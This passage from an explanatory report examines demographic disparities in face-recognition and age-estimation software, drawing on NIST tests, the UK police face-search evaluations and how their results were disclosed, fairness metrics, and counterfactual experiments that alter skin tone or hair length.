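Official records supplied everyone's age and sex, but only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other images, the researchers used country of birth as a stand-in for race and included only 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration. They did not measure skin tone or try to explain the errors they found.

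False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In the application photographs, they were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and also raised for Black and Asian people. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three, and the order of the groups depended more on the algorithm and the photographs than it did for false positives.

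### Why false positives and false negatives behave differently

A false negative happens when two photographs of the same person look too different to match, which depends heavily on the quality of the photographs. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page summarising the agency's later tests, lists underexposed dark skin and a camera at the wrong height for a very tall or short person among the causes. In the mugshots, which police took with a setup designed to photograph people of every race well, Black people had the lowest false negative rates of any racial group. In the poorer-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest rates.

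Even the mugshot result may have little to do with race. Faces change with age, so a longer interval between two photographs makes a false negative more likely. Grother and colleagues warn that the intervals may have differed between racial groups, which would make time a confounder.

False positives also occur with excellent photographs, because they depend on how similar the algorithm rates two strangers' faces. Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve, and an operator sets the threshold four standard deviations above the average. About 3.2 pairs in 100,000 will exceed it, close to the overall rate NIST now uses when it compares groups. If another group's scores run one standard deviation higher, the same threshold is only three standard deviations above that group's average, and about 135 pairs in 100,000 will exceed it, 43 times as many.

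The threshold stays the same for everyone because a system usually cannot adjust it to the person in the photograph. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies that ignore this by fixing the false positive rate at the same value for every group and then comparing false negative rates. This method in effect gives each group its own threshold and hides the disparity in false positives, which is the larger of the two.

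The false positive rate also depends on which strangers are paired in the test. Grother and colleagues cite a Department of Homeland Security study in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false positives as pairing people at random. A vendor who tests random pairs can therefore report a very low rate that would not apply to two women of similar age from the same country.

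### Algorithms developed in China

Some algorithms from Chinese developers reversed part of the usual pattern, with low false positive rates for East Asian faces that were sometimes lower than for white faces. In a 2022 summary of the study, NIST added that some Chinese algorithms gave more false positives for Europeans.

The reversal suggests that the disparity comes largely from how developers build their algorithms, because every developer's software should have more trouble with East Asian faces if they were inherently harder to tell apart. Training photographs are the obvious candidate. An algorithm trained on few East Asian faces has few examples from which to learn the features that distinguish them, so it may give pairs of East Asian strangers scores that are too high. Grother and colleagues treat the developer's location as a rough guide to the training data, and note that researchers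 had seen a similar pattern in 2011.

Still, this evidence is indirect, because NIST did not see the training data and companies in different countries may differ in other ways, such as the customers they design for. Error rates can also differ widely between groups that a developer's home market neglects. In Gender Shades, Face++ had its lowest error rate on darker-skinned men and one of the highest of any system on darker-skinned women.

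### From one comparison to a database search

The Security Industry Association, a trade body whose members include face-recognition companies, objects that the ratios sound more alarming than the underlying rates. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* notes that only four of 116 algorithms had a false positive rate above 1% for any racial group or either sex in the mugshots. It also mentions an algorithm with a rate of 0.025% for Black men.

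That is a fair point about unlocking a phone, where the software makes one comparison. A search makes one for every photograph in the database. For software that works through them one at a time, NIST gives the chance of at least one false positive in a database of *N* people as

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{search}} = 1 - (1 - \text{FPR}_{\text{pair}})^N$$

At a false match rate of 0.025% per comparison, a search of 1,000 photographs of Black men would return an innocent man about 22% of the time. For a group with a hundredth of that rate, the figure would be 0.25%. Operators can choose stricter thresholds, which lower both figures but do not make them equal.

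Some search algorithms avoid the problem by using the whole database instead of treating each comparison separately, so the formula does not apply to them. In the 2019 study, several developers, including the French company Idemia, submitted search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positive rates between groups.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (December 2025) describes a continuing test of face searches that NIST has since set up. The database holds border photographs of about 350,000 adults, and the search images are 858,098 better-quality photographs from application offices. NIST groups people by sex and by region of birth (Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia or South Asia). One algorithm's false positive rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, and about 19 times higher for West African women.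 With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

The figures of 200 and 19 partly reflect how many women from each group are in the database. It contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, and each additional person is another chance of a false positive. If most false positives involve people of the same sex and region, roughly correcting for these numbers lowers the ratio for East Asian women to about 60 and raises the ratio for West African women to about 50. By this estimate, the algorithm is about equally bad at telling women apart in the two groups, although their raw rates differ tenfold.

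For the same reason, NIST warns that these rates do not carry over to other databases. A police force whose database contains mostly West African women would get very different results from the same software. The force's choice of threshold would matter too, as a test of the British police's face-search system showed. Some investigators use no threshold and ask for, say, the 50 most similar faces. Every search for someone who isn't in the database then produces 50 wrong candidates, whatever the person's race, and any disparity in who becomes a suspect depends on the human reviewers. Grother and colleagues did not study those reviewers, and they used no photographs from the internet or security cameras. They advise anyone who runs a face system to measure its accuracy on their own images.

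Buyers can therefore now avoid large differences between groups, but such differences still exist. Depending on the supplier, the ratio between groups can be 3 or 200. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the leading algorithms for comparing two photographs had changed but disparities between groups remained.

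### Age estimation

Shops and websites increasingly use software that estimates age from a face, and NIST tests this software separately. One measure is the average error in years, ignoring whether the guess was too high or too low. Another is the false positive rate in a "Challenge 25" check, where anyone who appears under 25 must prove they are over 18. A false positive means a minor gets through without showing identification.

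A NIST update on age estimation showed progress for at least one group that face systems have often served badly. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, the Slovak company Innovatrics had reduced its average error to below 3.5 years for both East African men and East African women. Its errors were also low for men from East Asia, Eastern Europe and South East Asia. The German company Dermalog had the lowest Challenge 25 false positive rate, at 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point.

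Age-estimation software can have the same average error for two groups and still treat them unequally. Suppose it overestimates everyone's age by three years in one group and underestimates everyone's age by three years in another. The average error is three years in both groups, but minors in the first are more likely to pass an age check, and adults in the second are more likely to have to show identification. An auditor would need to know the direction of the errors and the error rates near the legal age limit to notice the difference.

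### When fairness measures disagree

A test with eight or fifty groups produces too many numbers to compare at a glance, so testers condense them into one. They can do this in several ways. The simplest is to divide the worst group's error rate by the best group's. NIST also reports two measures that an international standard for such tests requires. The first divides the worst rate by the geometric mean, which for *n* groups is the *n*th root of all their rates multiplied together:

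$$\frac{\max(r_1, \ldots, r_n)}{(r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n)^{1/n}}$$

The second is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is the average difference in rate between pairs of groups, divided by twice the average rate, so zero means all groups have the same rate.

Two invented systems show how these can conflict. Each has been tested on four groups, and lower values mean a fairer system on all three measures:

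| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| False positives per million, by group | 1, 100, 100, 100 | 25, 25, 25, 100 |
| Worst rate divided by best | 100 | 4 |
| Worst rate divided by geometric mean | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.33 | 0.43 |

System Q is fairer on the first two measures and system P on the third. P has the same error rate for three groups and a much lower one for the fourth, which makes its worst-to-best ratio very large. Q produces four times as many false positives for one group as for each of the others. Which system is worse depends on whether the aim is to keep any group from falling behind the rest or to keep the best and worst results close together. All three measures are ratios, so they don't show the overall level of error.

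*Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners, which found that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026) reports that the rankings of age-estimation software in NIST's 2026 results changed with the weight given to different ages, the demographic group, the image resolution and the age threshold. A vendor allowed to choose the measure after seeing the results can often find one that makes its product look good, so a buyer should fix the measure in advance and ask for the rates for every group.

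### Twitter's test of its own cropping model

Companies can also test their own systems group by group, and Twitter published one such test in 2021. The site automatically cropped large photographs using a model that predicted where people would look first. In 2020, users posted pictures showing a Black person and a white person together and complained that the preview tended to show the white person.

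Three of Twitter's researchers, Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra, repeated the experiment systematically in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. They joined randomly paired photographs of celebrities from different groups and recorded which person the model selected. At parity, each group would be selected half the time. The company reported a difference from parity of 8% in favour of women over men and 4% in favour of white people over Black people. The racial difference was 7% among women and 2% among men.

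Cropping has no correct answer, so this was a disparity in outputs, not errors. It was much smaller than the users' most striking examples suggested. The researchers identified one way the design could magnify small differences. The model scored every part of the picture, but the crop followed only the highest score, so a face that scored slightly lower could be cut from the preview entirely. Twitter stopped cropping most photographs automatically, which removed the problem without anyone having to establish why the model scored some faces higher.

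### Consent and richer labels

Better test sets need more photographs of people underrepresented in earlier sets, but collecting them can cause harm. After Gender Shades, IBM assembled a more diverse set of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people pictured. In many sets, strangers also guessed the labels, as they did for the members of parliament.

Sony's researchers tried to answer both criticisms with a benchmark that they published in *Nature* in November 2025 as *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants consented, were paid and can withdraw their photographs. They reported details about themselves, including their pronouns, age and ancestry, and the images have detailed labels for features such as hairstyle, lighting and pose.

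The sample of nearly 2,000 people is broad, but splitting it by several attributes leaves small groups, and volunteers who pose for a benchmark may not resemble the people a shop's camera records. The extra labels are more useful for investigating causes. Some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and Sony's researchers linked this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A test set labeled only by sex and skin tone would have shown the same gap but provided no data on hair to help explain it.

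## The UK police face-search system: a disparity known inside and not published

Police across the UK use software to search a shared database of faces. At some settings, the software produces far more false positives for Black women than for white people. Police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published the test results in December 2025.

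### How a search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people police have detained. An investigator submits a search image, such as a still from a security camera, a doorbell or a phone. Software from Cognitec scores how closely that face resembles the faces in the database and returns a list of candidates, most similar first. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test results.

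The length of the list depends on two settings, the maximum number of candidates and the match threshold. The software always fills the list if there is no threshold, but may return nobody if the threshold is high.

A trained operator then compares the faces by eye and passes any likely match to an investigating officer. The Home Office describes the results as intelligence, not evidence, and officers must look for other evidence before they act on a match.

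A false positive may turn someone in the database into a suspect because they look like the person in the search image. It does little direct harm to the person in the search image, who may well be the culprit.

### The test, and what the threshold does

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software that the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, ran for the Home Office. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, who came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, and stated their own ethnicity. The laboratory added reference photographs of the volunteers to about 180,000 real custody photographs, about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and White). It then ran 3,513 searches for people who had another photograph in the database and 3,914 for people who did not.

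With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. The right person ranked second in two others, and the software could not process the photograph in the remaining one. With so few failures, results could barely differ between groups, so testing only without a threshold would have revealed no problem.

The differences appeared when the laboratory applied a threshold and included searches for people who were not in the database. In the table below, correct matches are the share of searches that found a person who was in the database. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that returned at least one candidate. Results are grouped by the person in the search image, though most of the wrong candidates belonged to the same group as that person.

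| Match threshold | Correct matches, everyone | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
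| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, about 10% of searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned somebody else, compared with 0.1% for White women. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive, but the software then missed about 8% of the people it should have found, up from 1%.

Lowering the threshold shrinks the ratio between the rates for Black and White women but widens the difference. The rate for Black women is about 100 times the rate for White women at a threshold of 0.80, 12 times at 0.75 and five times at 0.70. The differences at those thresholds are about 10, 35 and 57 percentage points.

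The ratio of 100 is very imprecise. The rate of 0.04% for White volunteers has a standard error of the same size, which suggests that nearly all their false positives came from one person's photographs. One more such person could have halved the ratio. But chance cannot explain the gap, because the false positive rate for Black women plausibly lies between about 5% and 15%.

Skin tone alone does not explain the pattern either, because Black men had a false positive rate of 0.4% at the same threshold, compared with 5.3% for Asian men. Sex alone does not explain it, since Asian women had a lower rate than Asian men, although that difference could be due to chance. The laboratory recorded ethnicity but not skin tone, and did not investigate causes.

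Age could account for part of the gap if the Black women were younger than the other volunteers, because the laboratory did not adjust for it. The false positive rate was 5.2% for volunteers aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. Age is unlikely to account for the whole gap, because no age group had a rate close to the Black women's 9.9%. The test therefore shows a disparity, but it does not show whether the software relies on race, sex or any other characteristic.

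There was a different disparity at the strictest threshold, 0.90, where the software found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers it should have found, 91.3% of the White volunteers and 86.9% of the Black volunteers. Black men had few false positives at 0.80, but at 0.90 they had the lowest rate of correct matches, 83.0%.

### Who police search for

The National Physical Laboratory also examined who came top of the list when the person police were looking for wasn't in the database. It first assumed that police searched equally often for men and women of each ethnic group. On that assumption, at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the people wrongly ranked first, and White men made up 4%.

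The laboratory then adjusted the mix of searches to match police arrest figures, in which about 69% of those arrested were White men and 1% were Black women. The share of Black women among people wrongly ranked first fell to 9%, and the share of White men rose to 29%. The laboratory concluded that who police search for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does.

The software still skews the result. In the second calculation, Black women were wrongly ranked first nine times as often as their share of searches would suggest, and White men less than half as often. Asian men accounted for about 7% of searches and 27% of the wrong candidates ranked first. Without a threshold, the skew was smaller because every search returned a candidate, but far more searches produced a wrong one.

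### Why police results may differ

The test included only 45 to 86 people in each combination of sex and ethnic group. Many searches used different photographs of the same person, so they were not independent. None of the 60 Black women had a false positive at a threshold of 0.90, but up to 5% of Black women could still get one under the same conditions.

The photographs were also much better than many that police use. They were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The National Physical Laboratory warns that scores change with image quality, so police may need a different threshold for poor images. In Scotland, a review found that a "sizeable portion" of images collected between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches*.

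The size of the database may matter even more. The police database has about 106 times as many photographs as the test database. By NIST's formula for database searches, the 0.2% false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 becomes

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{106} \approx 19\%$$

This is only a rough guide, because some algorithms do not behave this way and results depend on the mix of people in the database. The test database had equal numbers from each group, while arrest figures suggest that the real one contains mostly White men. That would give White men more potential lookalikes and could narrow the gap between groups. Even so, police might need a stricter threshold than the table suggests to get the same false positive rate.

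The laboratory tested the software without the operators who review its results. They may reject most of the wrong candidates, or they may trust the software too much.

### What police chiefs knew

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey for the Guardian and the journalism organisation Liberty Investigates, reconstructs what happened from internal police documents. As early as 2022, the year after an upgrade to the search algorithm, Home Office tests found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. They also found that the upgrade had produced seven times as many correct matches.

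In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the National Physical Laboratory had found that the system produced more incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher match threshold. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but makes the searches much less useful.

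The fall from 56% to 14% is far steeper than the laboratory's figures for correct matches would suggest. Blurred or badly lit images may give even the right person a low score, so the higher threshold may have discarded many useful leads. Another possibility is that many of the matches at the lower threshold were wrong and losing them was an improvement. The percentages count all possible matches, whether or not they were correct, so they don't show which explanation is right. Police could have investigated by following up a sample of the candidates that the higher threshold removed.

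Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raised the question of whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. The trade-off is less stark with good photographs. In the laboratory's table, a threshold of 0.85 kept 97.4% of correct matches with few false positives. The trade-off could be much worse with the images police actually have.

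Meanwhile, in 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to run a face search before closing any investigation with a suitable image, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported. Police made more than 250,000 searches in 2024. At that rate, they would have made about 300,000 more between the September warning and publication.

### Publication and the official replies

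The Home Office released the results on 4 December 2025, the day it opened a public consultation on police face recognition. In its summary, it said that at the threshold police used, the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It did not give the threshold, and both the Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what it was.

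The summary gives the rate of correct matches at the police setting as over 99%. In the laboratory's test, the rate reached 99% only with a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, or with no threshold. This suggests that the police used one of the settings at which the software produced many more false positives for Black women than for White women, so "a limited set of circumstances" was a misleading description.

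The Home Office replied that it had already bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias", and that trained officers carefully reviewed every result before anyone acted on it. Police had also reissued their training and guidance and updated their equality assessments. Public bodies in Britain have a legal duty to consider how their policies affect equality. In the 2020 *Bridges* case, the court found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check its live facial recognition system adequately for bias.

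By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the documents Wilding and Boffey saw. That is only weak evidence that the checks worked. Nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match, and a force that doesn't trace mistakes back to a search would have nothing to report.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the problem only about a week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. She asked the Home Office for urgent clarification.

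### The replacement algorithm

The replacement comes from the French company Idemia. In NIST's 2019 study, some of Idemia's earlier search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test with the same volunteers and photographs. On Idemia's scoring scale, which is different, the highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest for the right person was 3,981, so any threshold between them gave no errors for any group.

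Idemia's error rates also differ less between groups than Cognitec's at settings that do produce errors. At a threshold with an overall false positive rate of 2.0%, Idemia's rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for White women. The ratio was between three and four, compared with about 100 for Cognitec at a similar overall rate. The laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups at Idemia's setting.

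But differences between groups appeared at other settings. When the laboratory raised the threshold until the software found only 95% of the people it should have found, it found 90.2% of the Black women and 98.3% of the Asian men. The error-free range may also disappear in practice. A database 100 times larger will contain closer lookalikes, which raises the highest wrong score, while blurred images lower the scores of correct matches. If some wrong matches score higher than some correct ones, police will again have to choose between missing suspects and listing innocent people.

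In December 2025, the Home Office planned to test the new algorithm in police work early in 2026. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a Home Office announcement of 4 November, describes it as "highly accurate and without bias". The laboratory's results show only that it made no errors on these photographs within a certain range of thresholds. Under the announced timetable, forces can use the algorithm only from 2027, more than two years after their chiefs learned of the problem.

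### The same volunteers in front of live cameras

Live face recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist of wanted people. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a test on video of the same volunteers walking past police cameras in London. At a threshold of 55, which police have used in some deployments, the system recognised 89% of those on the watchlist. With 18,000 images on the watchlist, the system gave about one false alert for every 5,700 times someone not on the list walked past.

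The laboratory judged the system fair between groups at that threshold, but not at a threshold of 50 with the same watchlist. There, the differences in false alerts between groups were statistically significant, and the rate for the worst-affected group exceeded the limit suggested in police guidance, one false alert per 1,000 passes. For live cameras too, a finding of fairness applies only to the threshold and watchlist tested.

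The favourable verdict at 55 rests on little evidence about differences in false alerts. Even with a watchlist of 180,000 images, only three volunteers triggered a false alert: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. Three cases are too few to reveal a difference unless it is very large. The National Physical Laboratory treats a difference that is not statistically significant as compatible with fairness, so a smaller test is easier to pass. Cen and Alur raised the same objection to New York's audits of hiring tools.

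### The inspection and the planned law

When the Home Office published the laboratory's results, it asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used face searches, and the inspectorate reported on 11 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which drew on the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence and not evidence, and some acted on possible matches without making enough other enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action.

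These findings weaken the Home Office's defence that human review protects people from the software's errors. They don't show how often human review fails, and the inspectors found serious over-reliance in only a few cases. But the laboratory had not tested the reviewers, so the defence depended on training and guidance that some investigators evidently did not follow.

The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some users had submitted images that were blurred or showed several faces. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which leaves the people in them exposed to false matches.

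Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to inspection figures in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. That share is well above the 56% and 14% in the police chiefs' documents. If the figures count the same thing, forces were not using the stricter 2024 threshold.

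The inspectors concluded that the law had not kept up with the technology. A week earlier, the Home Office had announced plans for a law on police face recognition and an independent watchdog. The watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. Police could use only systems that had passed rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the new body would take over and expand the work of existing bodies.

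A duty to test would not have prevented the secrecy in this case, because the Home Office had commissioned an independent test and police chiefs knew the results. In its announcement, the Home Office did not promise to publish future results or the thresholds that police use. In December 2025, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had called for timely publication of such research. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plans but asked how national technical standards would emerge and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. He expects the Police Reform Bill to contain the details, but the government had not yet put it before Parliament when he made his statement on 17 November.

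## Experiments that change skin tone and hold the rest of the image fixed

The British police tests showed that face-search software produced more false positives for Black women, but they could not show why, because the volunteers differed in much more than race and sex. An experimenter can avoid this problem by testing an image of a face and then a counterfactual image, which is the same image with one feature altered. Anyone with query access can run such a test, but it is hard to make an image that differs only in skin tone.

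### How the experiments work

Most of the experiments follow the same steps:

1. The researchers choose an attribute to change and list what has to stay fixed, such as hair, age, expression and lighting.
2. They make counterfactual images by recolouring real photographs, generating matched sets of invented faces, or giving written instructions to an image-editing model.
3. Human raters check that the attribute changed and the rest did not. The researchers discard the failures or record what else changed.
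4. The researchers run every version through the model and compare the outputs.
5. They estimate the average effect of the change, adjusting for any leftover differences that the raters noticed.

If $f(x_i, a)$ is the model's output for face *i* with the original attribute, and $f(x_i, a')$ its output for the altered copy, then over *n* faces

$$\text{average effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i, a') - f(x_i, a)\right]$$

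A model can rely on skin tone even when changing it barely moves the average score. Lightening the skin might raise the scores of half the faces and lower the scores of the other half by the same amount. Careful studies therefore also count how many individual outputs changed.

Human raters can reject most of the edited images. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, used an image-editing model to change the apparent sex of people in 1,352 photographs from two public collections. Five raters judged each edit, and the team kept only the 374 (28%) that at least three approved. A second panel agreed that the person's sex had changed correctly in more than 96% of these.

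### IBM's recoloured portraits

IBM was one of the companies named in Gender Shades. Later that year, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, tested whether skin colour explained the gap in accuracy. The team, from IBM Research, used the company's own commercial classifier, Watson, which scored each face from 0 (female) to 1 (male). They collected 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments as Gender Shades and labelled the skin as dark or light themselves. Watson correctly classified about 82.5% of the darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group.

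The team used a colour system that separates brightness from hue, and found that nearly all the variation in skin between the women's portraits was in brightness. They then recoloured the portraits in two ways. The simpler method adds a fixed amount to the brightness. It is fast, but the results can look unnatural. The other method, optimal transport, adjusts the brightness values to match those of a lighter or darker face while changing the picture as little as possible. The results look more realistic, but each image takes up to a minute, so the team made fewer versions with this method.

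| | Brightness shift | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women whose score moved by 0.1 or less when lightened | 86.6% | 76.6% |
| Darker-skinned women classified correctly only after lightening | 5 of 212 | 9 of 212 |
| Lighter-skinned women whose score moved by 0.1 or less when darkened | 96.3% | 92.1% |
| Lighter-skinned women misclassified only after darkening | 0 of 296 | 2 of 296 |

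Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. Lightening the women's skin by the more realistic method corrected the results for only nine of the 212, but that was about a quarter of Watson's roughly 37 original errors. If no other woman's result got worse, the error rate would fall from 17.5% to about 13%, still far above the 1.5% for lighter-skinned women. This method also shifted the average score slightly, by an amount that chance does not easily explain (95% confidence interval of −0.071 to −0.003). The experiment is good evidence that skin tone was not the main cause of Watson's gap, but it does not rule out a smaller contribution.

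The team next looked at hair, because most of the misclassified women had short hair. Watson correctly classified 75% of short-haired and 92% of long-haired darker-skinned women. For lighter-skinned women, the figures were 90% and 99.5%. Watson made more errors on short-haired women in both groups, but at each hair length it made more errors on darker-skinned women.

The researchers then trained new classifiers on portraits cropped to exclude the hair. These also did worse on darker-skinned women. One classifier was right for 66.3% of darker-skinned women, compared with 80.6% of lighter-skinned women. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that hair was not the cause of the gap either. This conclusion is weaker than the one about skin, because the new classifiers had only the face to use, whereas Watson could use both face and hair. The experiment shows that a gap can arise without hair, but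 not that hair had no effect on Watson's results.

The team suspected that the cause lay in the lips, eyes and cheeks, including make-up. Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, found some evidence that face shape plays a role. They trained networks of several designs on a dataset that included seven racial groups in roughly similar numbers. Every network was least accurate on Black women, with an average accuracy of 74.9%. The researchers compared the positions of points on the face and suggested that differences in bone structure could be responsible. But they used existing photographs, so they could not separate the effect of bone structure from that of other features that vary with it.

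### Matched grids of generated faces

Changing the length of someone's hair in a photograph is harder than recolouring their skin, so Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) generated synthetic faces for *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. All four researchers were affiliated with Amazon Web Services, and two were also affiliated with MIT or Caltech.

The researchers used StyleGAN2, an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. Small changes to the numbers produce a slightly different face. The researchers asked people to rate 5,000 random faces for attributes such as age, skin colour and hair length. For each attribute, they then found the direction of change in the numbers that altered it most.

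These directions overlapped. Moving towards shorter hair also made faces look more masculine. To fix this, the researchers subtracted from each direction the part it shared with the others. With two attributes, whose directions are $\mathbf{n}_1$ and $\mathbf{n}_2$, the corrected first direction is

$$\tilde{\mathbf{n}}_1 = \mathbf{n}_1 - \frac{\mathbf{n}_1 \cdot \mathbf{n}_2}{\mathbf{n}_2 \cdot \mathbf{n}_2}\,\mathbf{n}_2$$

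Moving along $\tilde{\mathbf{n}}_1$ leaves the estimated value of the second attribute unchanged. After this correction, the team could shorten the hair without making the face look more masculine.

The researchers generated 1,000 grids of eight faces. Each grid started from one random face and contained every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each image on each of eight scales, including facial hair, make-up and whether the image looked fake. A face generated as female counted as male if the raters saw a man. The researchers discarded unrealistic and ambiguous faces, which left 5,713 of the 8,000. They also removed children and teenagers, because the parliament portraits contained none, and analysed the remaining 5,335.

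The researchers tested two classifiers they had trained themselves, one on photographs of celebrities and the other on a more racially balanced set. On a replica of the parliament portraits, both were significantly worse on darker-skinned women, as the commercial systems had been. On the generated faces, they made more errors on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on women with longer hair. But their error rates did not differ consistently between light and dark skin when sex and hair length were the same.

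To separate the effects of all the rated features, the researchers fitted a logistic regression. If *p* is the probability that the classifier gets a face wrong, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_{17} x_{17}$$

Each *x* is 1 if the face has a given feature, such as short hair, and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient $\beta$ measures how much that feature changes the odds of an error when the other features stay the same. A coefficient of 0.7, for example, roughly doubles the odds. In this analysis, facial hair, sex, make-up, hair length and age had significant effects, but skin colour had a negligible effect.

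The coefficients measure causal effects only if the regression includes every feature that matters and the effects are roughly additive. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition fully holds. For instance, age and sex jointly affected errors in children and older people.

### Why found photographs gave a different answer

The same two classifiers were less accurate on darker-skinned women in the parliament portraits but about equally accurate on light and dark skin in the generated grids. Balakrishnan and colleagues think hair length explains most of the difference. Short hair was much more common among darker-skinned women in the portraits, which made hair length a confounder. In the grids, light-skinned and dark-skinned faces had the same range of hair lengths.

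Hair length probably explains part of the Gender Shades gap but not all of it, and how much it explains is uncertain. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that almost no lighter-skinned women in the portraits had short hair. Muthukumar and colleagues at IBM, who assembled their own copy of the dataset, counted 46% of lighter-skinned women and 72% of darker-skinned women as short-haired. The two teams must have defined short hair very differently. On the IBM team's labels, hair length is a weaker confounder, and Watson's accuracy still differed by skin type among women with hair of similar length.

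The explanation affects how developers might fix the problem. The portrait results suggest adding darker-skinned women to the training data. Balakrishnan and colleagues instead recommend adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every race. Either change might help, because a larger sample of darker-skinned women would probably include more women with short hair.

### Objections to the experiments

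Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test any of the commercial systems whose errors had started the argument. They explained that a company can change its system at any time, so nobody could reliably repeat the test, and that their own classifiers showed a similar pattern of errors. The second reason is weak, because two models can have the same error rates with different causes. IBM's study did test one of the commercial systems, Watson, in its recolouring experiment, although Krishnan and colleagues describe it as a test of an open-source classifier.

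In *Gender Slopes*, Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) submitted edited photographs to commercial services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai that attach descriptive labels to images. They started with web photographs of people in 129 occupations and varied the apparent sex or race of each face in several steps. They edited only the skin region of the face, so the hair and background stayed the same.

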